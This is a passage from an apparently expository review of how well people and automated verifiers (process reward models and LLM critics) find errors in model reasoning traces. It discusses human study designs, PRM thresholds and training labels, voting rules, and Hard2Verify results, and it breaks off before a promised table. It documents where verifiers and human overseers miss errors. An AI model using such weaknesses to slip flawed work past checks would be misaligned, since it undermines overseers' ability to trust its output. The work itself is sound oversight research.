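Planted errors let researchers score people and verifiers on the same traces, but a person's score also depends on the test conditions. A student reading ten short solutions in a classroom has a different task from an engineer reviewing an agent's work with a browser open. The human part of a comparison therefore needs as much planning as the choice of traces.

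### Designing the human arm

Most researchers recruit people who are easy to reach. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recruited 129 undergraduates through class announcements at two US universities for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Jaewoo Lim, Sungbok Shin and Sanghyun Hong recruited in the same way for *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, the study with 42 faulty traces mentioned earlier. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) paid crowdworkers on Prolific $12 an hour to judge how understandable traces were. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid professionals from finance, healthcare and other fields $70 an hour for *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*.

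Undergraduates are reasonable checkers for school-level problems. Nearly all of them could solve these problems themselves, so a missed error mostly reflects how carefully they read. On an Olympiad problem, a miss could also mean that the reader didn't understand the mathematics, and students would be a poor substitute for experts.

Giving each person more traces yields more data per recruit, but readers get tired, and ten answers from one careless reader are less informative than ten answers from ten people. Making half the traces faulty is efficient because it lets researchers measure misses and false alarms equally well. But that share is unrealistic for a model that rarely makes mistakes, and readers who have just found several errors in a row have good reason to expect another.

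Participants in these studies also knew they were supposed to judge whether something was correct, so detection rates from experiments probably overstate what people catch in everyday use. Lim and colleagues' question began "If you believe there is an error in this reasoning". People using a model at work get no such reminder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, one participant admitted to disengaging mentally when using such systems.

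Researchers also have to decide what readers may consult. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people use a web browser freely while checking an agent's answer, and many redid the task themselves. Free browsing is realistic, but the results then partly measure whether people can find the right answer independently, rather than whether they can find the error by reading. The same problem arises with code, where a reader who can run the program has a large advantage over one who can't.

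Logged time is hard to interpret because a web page open for six minutes may have been read for only two. Zhou and colleagues dropped four participants who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question, which left 125. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stopped timing when participants gave a verdict, before they wrote any explanation. Timing the verdict and the explanation separately would be best for comparing people with verifiers, since a critic has to write an explanation and a PRM doesn't.

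### Ten short solutions, nine of them faulty

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people check a model's reasoning. They used grade-school problems from GSM8K with solutions of four to seven steps. The pool contained 50 correct solutions and 450 with an inserted error, 50 for each of nine kinds, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. Each participant judged ten solutions in one of four formats and named the faulty step in any they marked incorrect. Participants had no time limit but couldn't go back and change an answer.

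One group read plain text. The other three groups saw the same reasoning one step at a time, as pseudo-code, or as a graph with arrows connecting the quantities. These three displays also had a summary of the problem, matching colors for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the solution.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
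| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because every participant saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one. Someone who marked all ten "incorrect" without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups.

The verdict column is therefore mostly a measure of recall:

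accuracy = (9 × recall + specificity) ÷ 10

Each person judged only one correct solution, so the accuracy figure alone barely constrains specificity. With plain text, recall was 70.6% if everyone accepted the correct solution and 81.7% if nobody did. With the graph, the limits are 84.0% and 95.1%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the people who used the graph caught more errors, however either group judged the correct solutions. But their balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.92. Zhou and colleagues chart the results for correct solutions separately, but each format has only about 30 such answers.

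Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but say a balanced test would have needed 18 questions, nine of them correct, which they thought would tire people out. That length was probably manageable, because 18 solutions at 65 seconds each take less than 20 minutes and they had planned for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. Participants also did not all need to see every kind of error. Giving each person five faulty and five correct solutions, and rotating the kinds of error between people, would have measured both rates in the same time.

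The localization figures are more informative, because marking every solution "incorrect" doesn't help anyone name the right step. A random guess among four to seven steps is right about one time in five, so 66.1% with plain text is well above chance, and the rise to 85.2% with the graph is large. However, participants named a step only after marking a solution incorrect, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether the percentages count missed errors as failures. If missed errors are excluded, people located a smaller share of all errors than these figures suggest, perhaps around 50% with plain text.

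The evidence on speed is weak. The graph saved 6.8 seconds on average, but times varied so much (standard deviation about 41 seconds) that no pair of formats differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. Three different measurements are unlikely to give the same H to two decimal places, so at least some of these results are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons of each interactive format with plain text have different values and support the gains in accuracy and localization.

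The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly in accuracy, so the benefit may come from features they share, such as the colors and the problem summary, rather than from the graph.

### One problem in six formats

Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 in six ways to produce reasoning traces with different structures, and planted errors in some of them. The traces were short, averaging 3.8 steps, and covered arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions that require combining several facts. The analysis included 50 of the 64 students who started.

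Lim and colleagues report how often participants located the error as a share of the faulty traces in which they named some step. This excludes cases where the participant missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". Their appendix gives the counts needed to also report localization as a share of all faulty traces, which is the measure used for verifiers on ProcessBench.

| Format | Right step, if any step named | Right step, all faulty traces | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
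|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought (plain steps) | 21/22 = 95.5% | 21/24 = 87.5% | 2/26 = 7.7% | 11 |
| Least-to-Most (a series of sub-questions) | 19/21 = 90.5% | 19/26 = 73.1% | 5/24 = 20.8% | 11 |
| Self-consistency (several attempts and a vote) | 30/41 = 73.2% | 30/46 = 65.2% | 13/104 = 12.5% | 0 |
| Standard prompt (no request for reasoning) | 15/25 = 60.0% | 15/26 = 57.7% | 3/24 = 12.5% | 3 |
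| Plan-and-Solve (a plan, then the solution) | 12/21 = 57.1% | 12/24 = 50.0% | 5/26 = 19.2% | 13 |
| Buffer of Thoughts (a stored template, filled in) | 12/23 = 52.2% | 12/27 = 44.4% | 4/23 = 17.4% | 7 |

Asking people which format they prefer does not replace testing how well they find errors with it. The most popular format, Plan-and-Solve, was one of the worst for finding errors. Readers failed to locate half of its errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of its clean traces. Least-to-Most received the most votes for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong, but it had the highest false-alarm rate.

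The mismatch is smaller than it first appears. Plain steps came only two votes behind Plan-and-Solve and won easily when participants chose the format that made errors easiest to detect. The false-alarm rates are also too imprecise to rank. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% represent two and five answers, and Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm. The localization gap between plain steps and Buffer of Thoughts is harder to attribute to chance.

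Two features of the design make the percentages hard to compare with a verifier's. Each participant checked the same problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors in only some of them. Anyone who had already read a clean version knew how the solution should go, whereas a verifier normally gets one trace with nothing to compare it to. The mix of subject matter also differed between formats, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the fact-combining questions only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts.

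The follow-up question about the type of error was less useful than it might have been, because only 43 of the 109 answers that named the right step also chose the intended type. With Plan-and-Solve, none of the 12 did. Some people who chose another type may have found the step by luck, but one reader could also easily call a wrong number a bad calculation while another calls it a false assumption. Asking for a short written reason and comparing it with the planted error would avoid this problem.

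Zhou and colleagues presented the same reasoning in different displays and found that plain text did worst. Lim and colleagues varied the reasoning within a single display, and plain steps did best. Both results can hold if people check best when the reasoning is simple and the display helps them keep track of it. Lim and colleagues also note that their formats differed in length and wording, so structure alone may not explain the differences in their results.

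Detection also depends on the type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), another study of planted flaws, recorded a low detection rate for omissions, which leave nothing false for a reader to notice. A comparison that tests people only on wrong calculations would overestimate their ability to locate errors.

### What happens as traces get longer

Solutions with four to seven steps are far shorter than the traces reasoning models now write, which can run to thousands of words. A reader of a long trace has to remember more and is more likely to skim.

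Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of length directly, although their longest text had only 150 words. They showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a model's step-by-step answer. In seven of the answers, the reasoning was sound but the conclusion contradicted it. By their statistical estimate, participants rejected 25% of these faulty answers when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length, and 31% when it was long.

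Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence for this is thin. They sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. With seven faulty answers in three groups, each group had only two or three questions, so one unusually easy question could produce the peak. The estimated detection rates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. The low level of detection is more striking than the differences between lengths, since these readers often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the paragraph above it.

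The user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closer to real long traces. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent browses the web and records its plans, actions and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The errors occurred naturally.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

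The second study tested three ways of summarizing the record. Participants recognized wrong answers in 9 of 23 judgments with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 of 23 with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan but not how well the agent carried out each step.

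For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the original display.

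That is a difference of two answers out of 48, and neither of them was a newly caught error. The published averages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
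| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. They also became more confident when they were wrong, and were more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught. The sample is small, and the interval for the increase in confidence when wrong barely excludes zero. Still, anyone testing an interface should record confidence as well as accuracy, because a wrongly confident reader has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

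Length may not explain why these 13 catches out of 24 fall below the rates for grade-school solutions, because the tasks, the readers and the kinds of error also differ. The agent studies also measured detection rather than localization, since participants judged the final answer and didn't have to name the step where the agent went wrong.

In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used full traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their system, ReTrace, divides a trace into phases with short summaries. Eighteen participants each read three traces, one as raw text and two in different ReTrace displays. They judged the final answer correctly 94.4% of the time with raw text, and 94.4% and 88.9% of the time with the two displays. However, the questions were easy enough to answer without the trace. One asked how many hair clips Natalia had sold if she sold 48 in April and half as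 many in May.

Felder and colleagues came closest to a localization task when they asked participants to find the point at which the model became confident in its answer. With raw text, 11 of 18 got it right, compared with 13 and 8 for the two displays. Participants also estimated how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work. Readers of raw text were typically off by 15 percentage points. Those using the displays were off by almost nothing, but the displays showed the figure on screen. People found ReTrace less tiring, and one participant said they had given up on reading raw traces, but none of this measures how well people find errors.

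Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked 16 people to find errors in long traces, one of which had 97 steps. The participants used a tool that flags suspicious steps and rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7, but the paper reports no score for how well they located errors. Chen and colleagues also had ten annotators label 13 traces with 2,030 sentences in total, but they used these labels as the reference for testing software, so the annotators' own accuracy is unknown.

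None of these studies reports the share of first errors that people locate in traces of thousands of words, and such direct measurements are rare if they exist at all. One likely reason is the reading time they require. If people locate 60% of errors in short traces and 45% in long ones, a study needs about 173 readings of faulty traces at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If half the traces are clean, it needs about 350 readings at each length. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word trace takes 20 minutes to read, so 350 readings of long traces would take more than 110 hours.

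Such a study would also have to separate length from difficulty, because models write more about harder problems. One way is to lengthen a single faulty solution with correct checks and abandoned approaches while leaving the planted error unchanged. Varying the error's position would then help distinguish readers who tire from those who skim throughout.

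## Running process reward models and critics

An automated verifier doesn't get tired, but its verdicts depend on its setup. A PRM's verdicts depend mostly on the source of its training labels and the score below which a step counts as an error. A critic's verdicts depend mostly on the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining their results.

### Training a PRM

Developers usually build a PRM from an ordinary language model. They add a small component that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step, then train the model on traces whose steps are labeled 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. Each score depends only on the problem and the trace up to that step. A PRM scoring step 2 of Maya's trace therefore can't use the 3.4 pens in step 4 as a clue, whereas a critic that reads the whole trace can.

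*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives the usual training penalty. For a step with label y and score q it is

loss = −[y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

If step 1 of Maya's trace has the label 1 and scores 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If step 2 has the label 0 and scores 0.70, the loss is 1.20. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over many thousands of labeled steps, so that errors like n = 2p score closer to 0.

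The step labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, or from another language model. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model judges each step without seeing the reference answer. Model labelling is easier to scale than human labelling, but the PRM may learn to miss the same errors as the labelling model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and relies instead on a language model's own evaluation of the traces. The resulting PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench was 8 to 14 points higher than that of a language model prompted to act as the judge.

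### What completions measure

A third source of labels is sampling. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, cuts a trace off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and compares the final answers with the known one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule that a step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

A label made this way records whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. Suppose Maya's trace stops after "n = 2p". Most completions will end at 10.2 items, but some will backtrack after getting 3.4 pens, which is impossible, and arrive at 12. If 10% of completions do this, the chance that at least one of eight is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the false step will be labelled "correct" more often than not. With 16 completions the chance rises to 81%, so extra sampling makes this mislabelling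 more common.

Valid steps on hard problems can also be labeled "incorrect" because all the completions fail. If a model can finish correctly from a valid step only 20% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

Developers can instead use the share of completions that succeed as the label. More samples make the label more precise, but it is still an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, which depends on the model that writes the completions. A stronger model would recover from "n = 2p" more often, so the same false step would get a higher label. The method also needs a final answer to compare against, which rules out most proofs.

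*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* models recovery explicitly. For each step, its PRM estimates the probability α that the step breaks a sound argument and the probability β that it repairs a broken one. If g is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

g × (1 − α) + (1 − g) × β

With g = 0.95, α = 0.60 and β = 0.05, the score drops to 0.38. It then stays low until a later step looks like a repair, whereas an ordinary PRM can return to a high score at the next tidy algebra step. The model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used PRM, by 5.6% on average when guiding a search for solutions. This result is evidence that the model guides search well, but it doesn't measure how well the model locates the first error.

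### Moving the threshold

A PRM's verdict is the first step that scores below a threshold, and 0.5 is only one possible choice. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to Maya's trace and to a clean one:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's trace (error in step 2) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Clean trace | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The verdicts then depend on the threshold:

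| Threshold | Maya's trace | Clean trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No error (missed) | No error (right) |
| 0.5 | Step 4 (too late) | No error (right) |
| 0.6 | Step 4 (too late) | Step 3 (false alarm) |
| 0.7 | Step 2 (right) | Step 3 (false alarm) |

No threshold gets both traces right, because identifying step 2 as the error requires a threshold above 0.62 and passing the clean trace requires one no higher than 0.58. Whoever runs the PRM has to decide which mistake is worse, and should choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled traces, because choosing it on the test traces will make the PRM look better than it is.

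Published false-positive rates can be hard to compare because papers define the term in opposite ways. In much of the PRM literature, the "positive" class is the valid step, so a false positive is an error that the PRM missed. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) follows this convention and reports a training method that substantially lowers the false-positive rate but rejects slightly more valid steps. Barkallah and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a false alarm, where a valid step is flagged as an error.

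### What a critic does

A critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its score can depend on the kind of verdict the prompt requests. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts on Olympiad-level solutions. One asked only for the number of the first incorrect step. The other asked for a yes or no on every step, and the researchers took the first "no" as the first error. With the second prompt, GPT-5's F1 for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but that of Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Stronger models generally did better with the second prompt and several weaker ones did worse, so anyone comparing critics should test each one with both prompts.

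Longer reasoning before the verdict also helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its F1 for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. But a long critique can still fail to check the solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59, but the critic repeated the faulty arithmetic and approved the solution.

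Some critics can run code instead of relying on their own arithmetic. The prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) spreads the check over several turns and lets the critic run Python up to three times. Running Python would settle the bandage count in the example above, but it wouldn't help with step 2 of Maya's trace, where the arithmetic is correct but based on a misreading.

A critic can read the whole trace at once or check it piece by piece. Reading the whole trace lets the critic see later signs of an error, but it must keep track of a long argument. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. The model checks each module separately, and a final call decides which objections are serious enough to report. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini on the Hard2Verify proofs, counting a step as flagged if any of eight runs flagged it,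 this method and a whole-trace critic each found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. Grading the original steps one at a time did worse than the modular method, with or without the rest of the solution as context.

The written critique is also useful after the verdict, when a model revises its solution. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of critics flagged steps in 877 competition solutions, and the model that wrote the solutions then tried again. It got 71.2% right when given only the numbers of the flagged steps, and 76.2% when also given the critics' descriptions and severity ratings. A conventional PRM can supply only the step numbers.

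### Repeated runs and voting

Two runs of the same critic on the same trace can give different verdicts, so many studies run it several times. Suppose each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular error. With five runs, a majority vote finds the error 16% of the time. An any-run rule, which flags the trace if at least one run reports an error, finds it 83% of the time. If each run also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a clean trace, a majority vote almost never raises one, but the any-run rule does 23% of the time. Majority voting therefore favors the verdict a single run is more likely to give, which on hard proofs is usually "no error".

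Results from Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and took a majority vote. With voting, the model passed 92.1% of error-free solutions, up from 78.6%, but it identified the erroneous step in only 18.8% of faulty ones, up from 18.0%.

Wang and colleagues compared the rules using three runs of gpt-oss-120b to check every step of the Hard2Verify solutions. The majority vote had an F1 of 67.4, about the same as a single run. Counting a step as faulty if any run flagged it raised F1 to 80.2. Having the runs debate their findings, under a moderator that could not see the trace, raised it to 82.3. With the weaker qwen3.6-27b, debate scored 72.5, slightly below the any-run rule's 73.5. Most of the benefit came from pooling findings, and debate added little on average.

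Extra runs help less when they all miss the same errors. On the refereed research proofs that Barkallah and colleagues tested, the whole-proof critic found hardly any further errors with more runs.

### How false alarms add up

When a verifier judges each step separately, it is more likely to wrongly flag an error in a correct trace as the trace gets longer. If it flags a valid step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a trace of n valid steps with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

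| Steps in a clean trace | Passed if f = 1% | Passed if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 150 | 22% | under 0.1% |

The last row is realistic. The competition solutions that Wang and colleagues checked, all written by the model nemotron-3-super, averaged 154 steps. Their panel of critics flagged about a third of the solutions that had reached the right answer. Nobody labelled the steps, so some of those flags may have been justified, but with so many successful solutions flagged, someone needs to review the flags.

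Real false alarms are not independent, and this softens the effect. In the Hard2Verify results, where solutions average 9.3 steps, three verifiers compare with the formula as follows:

| Verifier | Valid steps passed | Clean solutions passed, by the formula | Clean solutions actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (critic) | 94.4% | 58% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 36% | 55.6% |
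| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 13% | 27.8% |

GPT-5's false alarms evidently cluster in a few solutions. A likely reason is that the prompt required critics to mark every step that rests on an earlier error as wrong, so one mistaken flag near the start can lead to a run of others. Even so, a per-step accuracy of 80% or 90% is much worse than it sounds. If mistakes were independent, a verifier could wrongly flag only about one valid step in a thousand if it were to pass 90% of error-free 100-step traces.

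### PRMs that write

Some PRMs, like the one that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained, write out their reasoning before they label a step. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) began with the problems they saw in untrained critics. Changing a few words of the prompt could move F1 on ProcessBench by three or four points. Some critiques got stuck in loops, and some ignored the given solution and solved the problem from scratch, so no verdict could be extracted.

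To fix this, they had a reasoning model write critiques of PRM800K solutions, kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step, and lightly trained other models on them. This took about 8,000 step labels. They also trained a conventional PRM on 712,000 labels. The PRM that writes its reasoning outscored it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, which is good evidence that written reasoning helps, because both started from the same model. A model trained this way can still give a numerical score, the probability it assigns to the word "correct" when it gives its verdict, so users can set a threshold for it too.

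Zhou and colleagues found something like a threshold inside ordinary critics. They recorded the model's internal activations at the line break before it discussed each step, and compared cases where it then caught an error with cases where it missed one. Adding the average difference to the activations made the critic stricter, and a similar adjustment in the other direction made it more lenient. At the best settings, the strict version cut missed errors on competition problems by 33.3% and the lenient version cut false alarms by 56.5%. When either adjustment was applied to every trace, it reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, as changing a PRM's threshold does.

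### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues published Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test verifiers on the kind of mathematics the strongest models were then attempting. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the 2025 IMO, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produce solutions. Removing unsuitable responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a verifier can't simply compare the final answer with a memorized one.

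The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator labelled each solution, and three rounds of review followed. Annotators had the official solutions and could use the web, mathematical software and language models as aids. Allowing language models is a weakness in a test of language models, because if a model's output led an annotator to accept an incorrect step, that step would be labelled valid.

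Under the strict marking rules, a step fails if it rests on an earlier mistake or uses a result without proper justification. The annotators marked 780 steps as incorrect, and the published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were free of errors. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, of which 4 were error-free.

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 critics and 6 PRMs. These are some of the results for finding the first error, scored like ProcessBench F1:

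| Verifier | Clean solutions passed | Right step named in faulty solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.7% | 46.2% | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 44.4% | 25.6% | 32.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.3 |
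| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 42.9% | 10.1% | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.6% | 5.5% | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

The weaker critics mostly failed by approving almost everything. When labeling every step, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the valid steps but caught only 10.1% of the invalid ones. Its F1 on ProcessBench is 58.0, so a respectable score there did not predict its performance here. Seed-OSS-36B often accepted claims that the solution had only partly proved. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as holding everywhere, and Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap in the proof.

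The process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 95.9% of the faulty solutions, but it also flagged most of the error-free ones and rarely identified the right step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's F1 fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here. It flagged 78.0% of the faulty solutions and put its first flag on the right step in 28.1%. Longer solutions and harder mathematics probably explain part of the drop in F1. The marking rules may also contribute, since a step that would pass on ProcessBench can fail here for lack of justification.

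Pandit and colleagues describe such PRMs as far below random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline is for yes-or-no questions, but this task also requires finding the wrong step. A checker that flagged half the solutions and chose steps at random would name the right step about 5% of the time and have an F1 of roughly 10. The two Qwen PRMs clearly do better than this, while Skywork-PRM-7B does not.

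The table's comparison also unfairly favors critics over PRMs, because the leading critics are newer and stronger models. Among models of the same generation and size, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct prompted as a critic. The 7B PRM also scored about twice as high as the 7B critic (32.5 against 16.0). Training a model to score steps helped a great deal, but newer general models have since scored higher than these PRMs.

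The small samples limit what can be concluded from the table. GPT-5 passed 33 of the 42 clean solutions (78.6%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 88%). The PRMs' percentages are consistent with testing on only about 100 solutions, presumably because the others were used to set the thresholds. If so, the 55.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B means it passed 10 of 18 clean solutions.

GPT-5 also had more trouble locating errors than detecting them. With the prompt that asks about every step, it flagged 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but its first flag was on the right step in only 107 of them.

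### Where scores stand in 2026

Later studies using Hard2Verify mostly report a different score, which counts every step and not just the first error. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on that measure in 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the original prompt in 2026. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 69.7, which is for the harder task of identifying the first error.

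With a more elaborate prompt, Wang and colleagues measured 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last figure is lower than the 83.1 that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in the original study. The prompt is a more likely cause than a decline in the models. It told critics to report only defects they could describe very specifically, which would discourage them from flagging steps they were unsure about. gpt-oss-120b also scored lower with it, at 65.4 compared with 74.6 with the original prompt. A debate among three runs of that model reached 82.3, but this is a smaller advance than it appears, because it improved on a single run by 13 points with the same prompt and by fewer than 8 with the original one.

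Zhou and colleagues tested several open models on finding the first error. The best was FARE-20B, which was trained specifically to evaluate answers. It scored 41.5, which rose to 51.1 after they adjusted its strictness separately for each trace. This is a large improvement for a small model, but the score is still well below GPT-5's.

Critics also struggle with more advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 expert-labeled, model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The selection favored proofs on which repeated runs of a verifier had disagreed, so the set is harder than an ordinary sample. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% but rejected only 37.9%, so large, recent models can also approve too much.

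Kong and colleagues then gave credit for a rejection only if the critic's explanation and location of the error also matched the experts'. GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, and the best critic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 55.8%. In nearly one in five of its verdicts on invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected the proof but didn't match the experts' explanation or location. A study that scores only detection would count these as successes. The newest models in these studies date from mid-2026, so current ones may well do better.

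## Mathematics and science: people and models on the same traces

Hard2Verify has no human score to compare with GPT-5's 69.7, because no fresh expert took the test. A few studies in mathematics and science did have people and models judge the same traces, but their results depend heavily on what each group knew about the right answer.

### Early comparisons

In 2023, people were far better than models at finding simple slips. Tyen and colleagues had at least three annotators read each trace on four of their tasks, and the annotators almost always agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). GPT-4, the best model, was right on only about half of the traces, and its accuracy varied widely between tasks. When it reasoned about each step in turn, it scored 90.7% on tracking shuffled objects and 10.3% on logical deduction.

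The annotators have no accuracy score because their majority vote was used as the correct label. This hardly matters for these tasks, since anyone can check whether "phone" comes before "ponderosa" alphabetically, and annotators who nearly all agree on something that easy to check are very likely right.

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, did score people. They collected 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 on three tasks, and asked experts and 12 models whether each response contained an error. This was detection only. The experts judged a sample of 35 responses from each of six sets. On GPT-4's own responses, the shares of errors caught were:

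| Task | Experts | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a math word problem to a specification | 81.8% | 59.5% |
| Checking a claim against evidence | 95.5% | 11.9% |
| Deciding whether a factual question has an answer | 86.4% | 12.6% |

GPT-4 was usually right when it reported an error (its precision was 88% to 95%), so its problem was accepting faulty responses. Each expert figure is based on only about 22 faulty responses, so the 81.8% could be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. The experts' lead on the math task could therefore be small, but the other two gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Llama 2's errors were easier to spot. GPT-4 caught 86.9% of Llama 2's faulty responses to math problems, and the experts caught 96.7%.

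All these models are now several generations old, so neither study is a guide to the size of the gap today.

### Physicists and two debating models

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues tests models much closer to current ones. They drew on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that leading models still often fail, and kept only text questions that had a definite answer and required several steps of physical reasoning, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, producing 237 traces. Of these, 130 had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way.

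A team of physicists with relevant expertise and a team of two models labeled the traces separately. The physicists covered 174 traces before resources ran out. On the model team, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled every trace, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also wrote its own labels, and Claude then read the whole exchange and gave a final verdict. Where the two teams disagreed, the lead author chose the final label without seeing which team had proposed which label.

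Before the main study, six people had labeled 18 other traces in a pilot. The two sets of agreement figures are:

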